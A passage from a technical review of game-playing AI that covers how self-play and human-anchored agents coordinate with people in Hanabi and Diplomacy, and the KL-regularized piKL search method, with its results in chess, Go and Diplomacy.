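The self-play agents came from the 2020 study and had different network designs, so their row is not strictly comparable. Level 1 scored almost 21 points without any conventions. When paired with the human clone, it scored 5 points more than Other-Play, although it scored lower than Other-Play when paired with copies of itself.

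Other-Play scored 8.55 with the clone but 15.75 with people, and differences between the tests may explain the gap. The 2021 study scored a game as zero if the team lost all its lives, while the 2020 test let teams keep their points. The two studies also used different Other-Play agents, and people may have adapted to the agent, as they did in the kitchen experiment.

In the three-player game, the only one with a comparison available, the best Off-Belief level still scored lower with the clone (14.09) than the clone did with copies of itself (17.46). Some of this gap may come from conventions that an agent could not work out by reasoning from the rules.

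Later work has raised cross-play scores further. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports two-player scores above 24.45 from ordinary self-play with a larger entropy bonus, which rewards agents for keeping some randomness in their choice of actions. With the bonus at 0.01, agents scored best with copies of themselves but very poorly in cross-play. At 0.05, they scored slightly lower with their copies and almost as well in cross-play.

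The same change worked less well in the three other cooperative games that *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tested. In a card-matching game, a gap remained between cross-play scores and scores between copies at every setting. In a foraging game, the two scores came close but were never equal. In a version of *Overcooked*, cross-play scores caught up only after the bonus had substantially worsened play between copies. All of these scores come from agents playing other agents trained by the same method, so they don't show how well the agents would play with people.

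### What people thought of their partners

People may not want to play with an agent even if it scores reasonably well. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared Other-Play with SmartBot, a hand-written program that tracks what each player can deduce. After a practice game, 29 people played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. They rated the agent after every game and compared the two at the end.

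Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but participants favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight comparison questions, including which agent they preferred, trusted and understood better. They showed no clear preference on the eighth, about mental workload. Some people found Other-Play undemanding only because they had given up trying to work with it. One complained about its response to hints, saying "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

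Three people reached the study's highest score with Other-Play, 24 points, but all of them preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. Over three games, they totaled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same.

Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. They also note that Other-Play assumes a partner trained for the same purpose, whereas human players discuss conventions before games and review them afterwards. SmartBot's deductions also depend on a strong assumption, that its partner follows SmartBot's own rules, but people still found it easier to understand.

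The study had 29 participants, most of them experienced, so it could have missed a modest difference in score. It also compared only one learned agent with one hand-written agent, so it does not show that people dislike learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested, in a larger experiment with 241 people, whether measurements that need no human players can predict which agents people prefer.

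### Measuring meaning beyond the literal hint

Neither scores nor ratings reveal whether players are using implied meanings. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, look for them by comparing predicted and actual failures, as Fukushima and Puphal did for the human clone. For each card played, they calculate the literal failure probability, which is the chance that it would fail given only the content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The convention gap over N plays is

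(1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ,

where p̂ᵢ is the literal failure probability of play i, and yᵢ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. A positive gap means that players failed less often than the literal information predicts.

In the paper's worked example, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and that its rank is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3. The player can also see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 elsewhere. Subtracting every visible card from the deck leaves eight cards that this one could be:

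| Possible card | Copies left | Would it succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Five of the eight would fail, so the literal failure probability is 62.5%. If players in this position failed only 10% of the time, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player acts only on the game record, and the partner's choices reveal nothing about hidden cards beyond their literal content. They checked the calculation on about two million simulated plays that met these conditions, and the gap was −0.01 points. They then applied the calculation to recorded human games and to simulated games between rule-based programs.

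| Players | Plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Humans with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based AI pairs | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

Human pairs took risks that literal information could not justify, and usually succeeded. They failed 5.3% of the time, but would have failed 15.6% of the time if they had always played the card that looked safest. The rule-based programs mostly avoided risk. In 82% of their plays the card was certain to succeed, so the gap between the two failure rates is zero for those plays, whatever the partner meant by its hints.

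The average for humans with AI partners combines very different results for the three programs. Two of them, Full and Intentional, chose each hint to prompt a particular action from the human. The third, Outer, chose hints without reasoning about intent. People took similar risks with all three, but failed 14% of the time with Full, 18% with Intentional and 34% with Outer. The gap was +24.1, +20.2 and +6.2 points respectively, and the contrast with Outer held when the researchers compared the same people across partners. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand, but only 43.5% of the cards they pointed to were playable, compared with 57.4% for Full and 59.3% for Intentional.

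People can also read meaning into an AI partner's moves that isn't there. In human pairs, 22% of the cards played without a hint pointing to them failed, compared with the 69% predicted from the literal information in the hints. When people played with AI partners, 84% of their plays of such cards failed, compared with a predicted 72%. They may have applied inferences that work with other humans to programs that did not share them.

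Fukushima and colleagues also measured Off-Belief agents playing with copies of themselves, including a fifth level that the 2021 paper did not report. The gap between the literal failure probability and the actual failure rate rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 12.4, 16.9, 19.9 and 21.7 at levels 2 to 5. The cards that level 5 played had an average literal failure probability of 24%, three times that of level 1, but only 2.4% of its plays failed, compared with 6.3% at level 1. This fits the design, in which each level draws more inferences from a partner's choices. However, the test used only one trained agent per level.

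A larger gap does not necessarily mean better play. Full's own plays had a gap of +16.9 points and failed 15% of the time. Intentional and Outer almost never failed, but had gaps of zero because they played almost only safe cards. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the overall gap. A level 1 agent with a level 5 partner had a gap of +0.1 points overall, but −19.5 on cards that no hint had pointed to.

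The comparison between humans and AI has further limits. The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes a system of conventions, so they probably use more conventions than casual players do. Two people made more than half of the human plays with AI partners, although the gap is still +14.6 points when every participant has equal weight. The AI pairs were hand-written programs, so their result does not apply to self-play agents. A self-play pair with a private code could also have a large gap, because its plays would look risky and still succeed.

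The gap also doesn't show which conventions players use or whether two players share them. Even a simple program that always plays the card its partner points to reached +15.5 points with a partner that hinted playable cards. The similar gaps of human pairs and level 5 agents therefore don't show that people and these agents could play well together. Testing that requires games with people or data about how people play. Later researchers used such data to train Hanabi agents and to build a 2025 challenge for coordinating with human proxies.

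## Diplomacy: self-play from scratch and from human games

The board game Diplomacy combines the competition of Go with the cooperation of Hanabi, because only one player can win outright but nobody gets far without help from rivals. Researchers have trained Diplomacy agents by self-play starting either from random play or from a model trained to imitate human players. Comparing the two shows how much starting from human play affects the conventions agents end up with.

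### Orders, supports and scores

Seven players each control a European power of the early 20th century on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one unit for each. Capturing more centres lets a player build more units, and a player who controls 18 centres wins.

Each turn, all players secretly write orders for their units and then reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit, or help carry an army across water. The game has no dice and all units are equally strong, so a player needs support to take a defended province.

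*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how orders interact. France orders its army in Paris to move to Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich to move there too. The two armies are equally strong, so they bounce and neither moves. If a French army in Marseille supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseille on the same turn, the support fails and the armies bounce.

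A support order specifies the exact move it backs and has no effect if the other unit does something else. Two players who want to take a province from a third therefore need to agree on who attacks and who supports. If both attack, they bounce, and if both support, nobody moves. Either arrangement works, as with the two options in the A/B game, but each player has to choose before seeing the other's orders.

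In the full game, players negotiate before each turn. The research in this section uses no-press Diplomacy, which bans messages, so players can communicate only through their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes some of the signals that people use. A player can propose an alliance by supporting a rival's unit, or propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. A newcomer could perhaps guess the meaning of the first signal from the rules, but not the second.

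Many games end in a draw, and most of the studies below then use sum-of-squares scoring. A player with Cᵢ centres receives

Cᵢ² / Σ Cⱼ²,

where the sum covers all players. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players average one seventh each, or 14.3%, which serves as par. To compare two agents, researchers usually place one copy of the first in games with six copies of the second, then swap their roles.

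### Early self-play from a human clone

Paquette and colleagues trained a model called DipNet to imitate human players, using a dataset of more than 150,000 human games. It predicted 61.3% of individual orders correctly when given the player's earlier orders for that turn. They then trained DipNet further through self-play, with rewards for capturing supply centres and for the final result. This was human initialisation, because the agent started from human play but nothing kept it close to human play afterwards.

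Self-play did not improve the agent's overall rating. One self-play agent won 14.0% of its games against six clones, while one clone won only 6.2% against six self-play agents. Training made a group of agents harder for an outsider to beat, but did not make an agent clearly better when it played alone against the human-like clones.

Other tests of the same agents gave mixed results. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), the self-play agent scored 18.9% among six DipNets but 10.5% among six copies of a newer human-imitating agent. DipNet scored 11.6% among copies of that newer agent. These matches do not clearly show that self-play made the agent worse among human-imitating agents, although Bakhtin and colleagues later summarised the 2019 work as finding this.

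The way the agents cooperated showed clearer evidence of drift. Paquette and colleagues counted supports given to another player's unit, and called a support effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it. After self-play, supports for other players rose from 7.4% to 9.1% of all supports, but the share of them that were effective fell from 10.2% to 5.3%. In human no-press games, 14.7% of supports were for other players, and 7.7% of those were effective. They conclude that coordination learned from people deteriorated during self-play, and compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other and simple reinforcement learning fails to find cooperation. If so, the agents may have become worse at cooperating rather than learning a different way to do it.

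Anthony and colleagues had more success with a method that also starts from a network trained to imitate human players. On each turn, the method samples candidate actions for a player, each a full set of orders for that player's units. It then samples likely actions for the six opponents, uses a value network to estimate how well each candidate does against them, and plays the one with the highest estimate. The networks learn to predict these choices and the results of the games, and the process repeats.

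The candidates can come from the original human clone, the latest trained policy, or both. Anthony and colleagues tested these and other options and averaged the results over several versions of the method. They scored a win as 1 and gave each survivor an equal share if the game reached a time limit.

| Source of candidate actions | One agent among six DipNets | One DipNet among six agents | One agent among six from a mixed pool of trained agents |
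|---|---|---|---|
| Human clone | 25.5% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| Latest policy | 13.7% | 1.6% | 14.4% |
| Half from each | 21.4% | 1.5% | 15.5% |

Agents that chose only from moves suggested by the latest policy were competitive with other trained agents, but did no better than average among DipNets. Anthony and colleagues suggest that human candidate moves help by keeping the agent close to human play. The method already used the clone throughout training, although it did not penalise the agent for departing from the clone's play.

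As training continued, agents quickly overtook the human-like DipNet, but their scores in games with it then levelled off, while their scores among other trained agents kept rising. Compared with the clone, they also supported other players' attacks much more often and other players' defences much less often, and they were at peace with their neighbours less of the time.

### SearchBot: planning with a clone

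Gray and colleagues improved on a clone of human play without reinforcement learning. They trained the clone, which they call the blueprint, on 46,148 human games, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. Their agent, SearchBot, then plans one turn ahead during play.

For each player, SearchBot takes the actions to which the blueprint assigns the highest probability, usually about five for every unit the player controls. It then uses regret matching to look for an equilibrium of the current turn, assuming that everyone follows the blueprint afterwards. Regret matching simulates the turn hundreds or thousands of times. After each simulation, it calculates how much better or worse each action would have done than the player's current mix of actions, and adds the difference to that action's running total. In the next simulation, each player chooses among the actions with positive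 totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals.

Regret matching is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games and a few other types of game, but it worked well in Diplomacy. In 116 anonymous games on webdiplomacy.net, SearchBot had an average score of 26.6% and ranked 17th of 901 players. The winner and runner-up of the 2017 world championship played 35 games against six SearchBots and had an average score of only 5.7%.

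Each SearchBot runs its own search, so seven copies could settle on incompatible equilibria. Gray and colleagues tested this by averaging policies from separate searches, and found that the averages were about as close to equilibrium as the individual policies. In these tests, starting from the same human blueprint was enough to make the searches compatible.

### How DORA learns

The following year, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA, starting from random play. Like AlphaZero, DORA searches during self-play and trains its networks on the results. A proposal network suggests actions for each player, and a value network estimates each player's future score from a position.

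At each position, the proposal network suggests up to 50 actions per player. Regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium among them, using the value network to judge the positions they lead to. The players usually follow this equilibrium, but sometimes choose one of the suggested actions at random in order to explore. The value network then learns to predict

r(s) + γ Σ σ(a) · V(f(s, a)),

where s is the current position, a is a combination of actions by all players, and σ(a) is its probability in the equilibrium. The next position is f(s, a), V is the current value estimate, r(s) is any immediate reward, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The proposal network learns to suggest the actions that the equilibrium used.

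A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions, so a good one may never appear among the suggestions. In one game against a person, DORA's France seemed to be in a strong position, but two of Austria's more than four million legal actions would have destroyed a French army. People found the winning reply quickly, but an earlier version of the agent missed it.

To find such actions, DORA takes one of the better actions it already has and gives new random orders to a cluster of neighbouring units. It tries about 1,000 variants during training and adds the best one if it improves on the current equilibrium by enough. It then recomputes the equilibrium and repeats this a few times. Changing a few nearby units works much better than choosing random orders for every unit, because most random combinations are useless.

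### Two players: better than top humans

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested this method on a two-player version of Diplomacy in which France plays Austria on the full map with almost all the usual rules. The two-player game is zero-sum, so DORA did not need to share another player's conventions to win.

Five leading players of this version, including the one ranked first on webdiplomacy.net, played against DORA and could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side, for an overall average of 87%.

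Part of that score came from luck, because good players have to randomise their orders so that opponents can't predict them. To correct for this, the researchers compared the estimated value of each action DORA played with the average value of the actions it might have played, given what the opponent did. Subtracting these differences reduced the average score to 78%, still far above the 50% of an even match.

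DORA was not at an exact equilibrium, since an agent trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of their games. But DORA's performance still shows that self-play from scratch can handle Diplomacy's enormous number of actions. If the same method does badly with human-like players in the seven-player game, the number of actions alone is probably not the reason.

### Seven players: several ways to play well

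For the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues trained one version of DORA from scratch and another agent, HumanDNVI-NPU, from human play. The table shows each agent's average score when one copy of it plays against six copies of another agent.

| Single agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
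| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, somewhat below the 14.3% expected if all seven players were equally strong. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Each agent does badly when the other is in the majority, whereas an agent that was simply stronger should have done well even when outnumbered.

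A second DORA, trained identically from a different random seed, gives better evidence, because the two agents should be about equally strong. One scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, and 3.2% with the roles reversed. In a two-player zero-sum game, two equilibrium policies would tie. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that seven-player Diplomacy probably has several incompatible equilibria, and that different self-play runs can settle on different ones. They attribute this to the need for orders and supports to match. When two players would gain by attacking a third together, each choice of attacker, supporter and target can be stable once everyone expects it.

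The scores show that each DORA plays much better with its own copies than with the other DORA. They do not prove that any of these agents reached an equilibrium. A proof would have to show that no policy could do better against six copies of an agent than the agent itself does, and the tests cover only a few policies.

The gap between 11.0% and 1.1% needs a separate explanation. An outnumbered agent can score very poorly even if it shares the majority's conventions. In Gray and colleagues' tests, for example, SearchBot's blueprint scored only 0.9% against six SearchBots, even though SearchBot draws all its candidate actions from that blueprint. SearchBot's low score among DORAs may therefore owe as much to DORA's strength as to unfamiliar conventions.

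DORA's strength may also have kept its score among SearchBots close to par despite the mismatch. One DORA playing against six HumanDNVI-NPUs, which are much stronger than SearchBot, scored only 2.2%, and one HumanDNVI-NPU playing against six DORAs scored only 3.2%.

DORA's low score among SearchBots also came partly from generally weak play. The seven-player game takes much longer to simulate, so the researchers used a smaller network than in the two-player game and left out the search for new actions early in training. In a separate test, an agent trained from scratch without that search scored 3.5% among six SearchBots, and briefly training it further with the search raised its score to 8.0%. More training or a better search might have raised DORA's 11.0% as well, but would not have rewarded it for learning human conventions.

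A single agent's score against six human-like players is more relevant if the agent will play with people. DORA scored about the same in a later tournament with real people, where it averaged 13%.

### Starting from human play

HumanDNVI-NPU uses almost the same learning method as DORA, but both of its networks start from human games. It scores 36.3% against six SearchBots, more than three times DORA's score. The initial policy therefore strongly affected which way of playing the agent learned, as it does in the A/B game.

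But starting from the human clone was not enough to get this result. During training, Bakhtin and colleagues also froze the proposal network, which chose candidate actions, so that every candidate came from the human clone. (NPU stands for "no proposal update".) A second proposal network learned from the search results, but the agent used it only after training. They also stopped after 50,000 training updates, because longer training lowered the agent's score with human-like players.

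They also report results without these measures. The first row of the table shows an agent that searches like SearchBot but uses a newer network, trained on human games without reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Training updates in self-play | Among six SearchBots | Among six DipNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with human-trained networks | None | 13.9% | 48.1% |
| Human start, proposals updated | 100,000 | 20.5% | 30.6% |
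| Human start, proposals updated | 300,000 | 18.6% | 25.3% |
| Human start, proposals frozen | 50,000 | 36.3% | 45.6% |
| Human start, proposals frozen | 100,000 | 34.3% | 41.4% |
| Human start, proposals frozen | 300,000 | 28.4% | 35.9% |
| DORA (random start) | 600,000 | 11.0% | 22.8% |

Among SearchBots, the agent with updated proposals scored 14 points less than the frozen version after the same 100,000 updates. By 300,000 updates, its score among DipNets was close to DORA's, although it had started from human play and DORA from scratch. Both versions also got worse with further training, among both SearchBots and DipNets. Each score has a standard error of two to three points, so chance could explain any single drop between neighbouring rows. But all the changes go in the same direction, and chance is less likely to explain the frozen version's total fall between 50,000 and 300,000 updates.

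Reinforcement learning helped in only one of the two columns. Every agent with a human start did better than search alone when playing among SearchBots, but none did among DipNets, which imitate people without any planning. A value network trained on human games may already suit opponents that make the same mistakes as the clone, leaving less for self-play to improve.

Both opponents are also only proxies for human players. An agent could score lower against them because it no longer fits their quirks, while still playing well with people. But in later measurements on human games, agents trained without an anchor also became worse at predicting real players' moves.

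When Bakhtin and colleagues used the frozen network's human proposals during play as well as in training, the agent's score among SearchBots after 50,000 updates fell from 36.3% to 25.7%. The learned proposals made the agent stronger, but training with them moved it away from play that worked with human-like partners. The researchers left open how to get both benefits.

Freezing the proposals is a crude way to keep an agent near human play. It excludes actions that are very unlikely under the clone's policy, but the search then compares the remaining actions only by estimated value, even if people play one of them half the time and another once in a hundred games. Those estimates also change throughout training, because the value network learns from games between copies of the agent. Although every candidate action came from the human clone, the agent's score among SearchBots fell from 36.3%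 to 28.4% between 50,000 and 300,000 updates.

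## piKL: planning with a penalty for leaving human play

The Diplomacy agents in the previous section used human play to suggest actions, but not to choose among them. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) based the choice partly on how likely a human would be to take each action. Their method, piKL, penalises a planning agent for moving away from a clone of human play. It runs while the agent is playing, so it needs no further training once there is a clone and a way to estimate values. They tested it in Diplomacy and Hanabi, and a closely related form of tree search in chess and Go.

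### The penalty and the update rule

On each turn, every player i in the agent's simulation tries to maximise

u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ‖τᵢ).

Here πᵢ is the player's policy for the turn, π₋ᵢ is everyone else's policies, u is the player's expected reward, and τᵢ is the anchor policy, a clone of human play. When λ is zero, this is ordinary planning, and when λ is very large, the player copies the clone. AlphaStar's training used a similar penalty, but piKL applies it when planning each move. The penalty also applies to the simulated opponents, so the agent plans as if all the players stay fairly close to human habits.

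To find these policies, piKL modifies an algorithm called hedge, which approximates an equilibrium in much the same way as SearchBot's regret matching. In each iteration, it works out what every action a would have earned against the other players' simulated actions, and updates a running average, Q(a). The player's next policy gives each action a probability proportional to

exp( Q(a) / κ ).

The temperature κ (kappa) starts high, keeping the probabilities fairly even, and falls over the iterations, concentrating them on the best actions.

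The modified algorithm, piKL-hedge, adds the anchor to this formula. In the notation of Bakhtin and colleagues, the probabilities become proportional to

exp( (Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ) ).

An action that people rarely play has a very negative ln τ(a), so it needs a high Q(a) to compensate. After the last iteration, the agent averages its policies from all iterations and samples the move it plays from that average.

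As κ approaches zero, the formula simplifies to

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ ),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The agent takes the human probability of each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value. If the values are fixed, this policy is exactly the one that maximises reward minus the penalty. For any two actions a and b, it gives

π(a) / π(b) = ( τ(a) / τ(b) ) · exp( (Q(a) − Q(b)) / λ ).

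An action that is better by λ therefore has its odds multiplied by e, about 2.7.

### An example with three actions

Suppose people choose among three actions with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the actions are worth 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, so the most common human choice is slightly worse than the other two. These values stay fixed here, though in a real game they would change as the other players adjusted.

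| Policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Average value | KL divergence from the clone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human clone | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.520 | 0 |
| piKL, λ = 1 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.522 | 0.001 |
| piKL, λ = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.540 | 0.11 |
| piKL, λ = 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.600 | 1.61 |

At λ = 1, the difference in value barely matters. At λ = 0.01, the agent almost never plays the most common human action, because that action is worth 0.1 points less. But it still plays action 2 three times as often as action 3, as people do. These two actions have equal value, so ordinary planning would choose between them by chance.

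A choice between conventions is like the choice between actions 2 and 3, so a small λ can correct human mistakes while keeping human conventions. How small λ can be depends on how accurate the value estimates are. An error of λ × ln 3 in the difference between two values is enough to cancel a 3-to-1 human preference. That error is 0.011 at λ = 0.01 and 0.0011 at λ = 0.001.

### What the proofs guarantee

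Jacob and colleagues measure the algorithm's progress by regret, which is how much more a player would have earned, after penalties, with the best single policy in hindsight. They prove that a player's total regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of iterations, whatever the other players do. The average regret per iteration therefore shrinks to zero. The original proof requires a sufficiently small learning rate, a condition that Bakhtin and colleagues later removed.

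A further theorem limits how far the agent can move from the anchor. In a game with any number of players, the KL divergence from the average policy to the anchor is at most

( R/T + D ) / λ,

where R is the total regret after T iterations and D is an upper bound on the player's reward. This bound is loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.1, it allows a divergence of 10 nats in the long run. In the A/B game, an agent that always chose the wrong convention was only 3 nats from human play.

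The results are stronger for two-player zero-sum games, where the players' average policies converge to an equilibrium of the game with penalties included. This is also an approximate equilibrium of the original game. No player could gain more than λβ in that game by switching policies, where β is ln(1/τ(a)) for the action a to which the clone gives the lowest probability. If that probability is 1%, β is about 4.6, and with λ at 0.01 a player could gain at most 0.046. Bakhtin and colleagues add that the equilibrium with penalties is unique and that the latest policies also converge to it.

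These convergence results do not cover seven-player Diplomacy. The penalty also does not always leave a single equilibrium in a cooperative game. In the A/B game, a λ of 0.1 was too small to undo an established convention of choosing B.

When the anchor gives every action the same probability, piKL-hedge reduces to an older model from economics, the quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose worse actions less often but still sometimes choose them. piKL also accounts for people favouring some actions for reasons other than their value.

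### Tree search already contains a penalty

The tree search in AlphaGo and AlphaZero has a similar effect, although its designers did not derive it from a penalty. In AlphaZero's version of the formula given earlier for AlphaGo, the search next tries the move with the highest

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where τ(a) is the policy network's probability for the move (P in the earlier formula), n(a) is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits and c is a constant. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that this rule moves the search's distribution of visits towards the policy π that maximises

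Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(τ‖π), with λ = c · √N / (k + N),

where k is the number of legal moves. The search therefore balances value against distance from the policy network. In AlphaZero that network came from self-play, so the search stayed near the program's own earlier habits. AlphaGo used a clone of human play, so its search was already a form of human-anchored planning. Because λ shrinks as the number of visits grows, a long search gradually overrides the clone. A developer who wants human-like play can keep the search short or raise c.

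The KL divergence runs in opposite directions in the two methods. piKL uses the agent-to-human direction, KL(π‖τ), so the agent can drop a human habit at a limited cost. Tree search uses the human-to-agent direction, KL(τ‖π), which makes dropping one completely infinitely costly. The best policy under the tree search penalty is

π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the three actions above, the two formulas give these results.

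| λ | piKL | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78, 0.16, 0.05 | 0.78, 0.16, 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.34, 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.00, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.08, 0.69, 0.23 |

Tree search and piKL both keep the 3-to-1 preference between the equally good actions. At λ = 0.01, tree search still plays the worse action that humans favour 8% of the time, while piKL plays it about once in 5,000 turns. Jacob and colleagues chose their direction for the KL penalty because it made the analysis and programming easier. In their experience, the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one.

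### Chess and Go: some search predicts people better

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Maia, a family of networks that predict the moves of players at particular ratings. Each network learned from about 10 million games on the online server Lichess. Maia1900 imitates players rated 1900 to 1999, but it plays hundreds of Elo points below them in all but the fastest games. For Go, the researchers trained their own network to imitate human play, using about 73,000 professional games.

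They then added a tree search with 50 simulated lines per move and varied c. A lower c gives the clone less influence. The first four rows of the table show how often the most probable move matched the human's, and the last two show how often the program with search beat the clone playing without it.

| | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, chess players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
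| Accuracy, chess players rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Accuracy, chess players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Accuracy, Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Wins against Maia1900 | – | 72.2% | 79.5% | 88.0% | 92.2% | 94.4% |
| Wins against the Go clone | – | 73.2% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 94.6% | 96.4% |

Each reduction in c made the program stronger, but accuracy rose and then fell. At c = 2, search raised Maia1900's accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3% and the Go clone's from 57.8% to 58.5%, and the searching programs beat the clones in about 88% of games. The accuracy gains are small but well beyond the standard error of about 0.1 points. Search also improved the probabilities given to the whole range of human moves, not just the accuracy of the top choice.

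Some planning helps predict human moves because strong players plan too. A clone doesn't look ahead, so it sometimes gives a high probability to a move that looks natural but loses a piece a few turns later. A strong player looks ahead and avoids the move, as does a short search. The results fit this explanation, since the gain in accuracy from search grew with players' ratings, from 0.2 points at 1100 to 0.5 at 1500 and 1.1 at 1900. For 1900-rated players, the gain also rose from 0.8 points in three-minute games to about 2 in the slowest games, where people have more time to think, although the sample of slow games was small.

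Too much planning makes the prediction less accurate because the agent acts on differences in value that people don't notice. In the piKL formula, λ = 0.1 cuts the odds of a blunder that loses 0.5 points by a factor of about 150, while a difference of 0.02 between two sound moves changes their odds by only 22%. At λ = 0.001, the same 0.02 difference changes the odds by a factor of almost 500 million. The agent then nearly always plays the move with the slightly higher estimate, even if people strongly prefer the other and the estimate is wrong.

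Earlier research on Maia had found that adding tree search made its predictions much worse, but that search used a standard engine's settings, which are tuned for strength. Jacob and colleagues also tested three networks from KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that learns by self-play. The networks matched 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves, compared with 57.8% for the clone.

### Diplomacy: the same accuracy or a higher score

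In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues compared piKL-hedge with ordinary hedge and with regret matching. All three searched one turn ahead, used the same value network, and considered up to 30 actions per player that were likely under the clone. They differed only in how they chose among those actions. The table gives average scores in games with the clone, where equal players would score 14.3%.

| Agent | One agent among six clones | One clone among six agents |
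|---|---|---|
| piKL, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| piKL, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 2.5% |
| piKL, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| piKL, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 2.1% |
| piKL, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% | 1.6% |
| Hedge | 46.5% | 1.5% |
| Regret matching | 46.2% | 1.4% |

At λ = 0.1, piKL played better than the clone and predicted human orders about as accurately. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 6 points higher than hedge or regret matching in games with the clones, and its predictions were about 6% more accurate. A light penalty therefore improved the agent's score with human-like players, probably because it helped the agent predict them more realistically. Unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted people better than the clone did.

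These results also show that limiting an agent to plausible human actions isn't enough to make it play like a person. Hedge and regret matching chose from the same list of human-derived actions as piKL but were much worse at predicting what people did. The agents that Bakhtin and colleagues trained in 2021 were worse still at prediction. HumanDNVI-NPU, which started from human play, predicted 37.8% of orders, and DORA, which started from scratch, predicted 29.1%.

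The evidence that piKL plays better overall is weaker. In another test, the researchers filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents, some human-like and some not. At λ = 0.001, piKL averaged 32.9% and regret matching 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. At the other four settings, piKL tied with regret matching or scored lower, and at λ = 0.1 it scored 15.6% to regret matching's 36.8%. The penalty helped most clearly in games where most of the other players resembled people.

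### Hanabi: fewer mistakes with the same conventions

The Diplomacy method doesn't apply directly to Hanabi because of the hidden cards, so Jacob and colleagues adapted SPARTA, a search method for cooperative games with hidden information. SPARTA starts from a policy that it assumes all players share. Before each move, it samples hands that the player might hold, given the game so far. It then tries each legal action on those hands, simulates the rest of the game with the shared policy, and picks the action with the highest average score.

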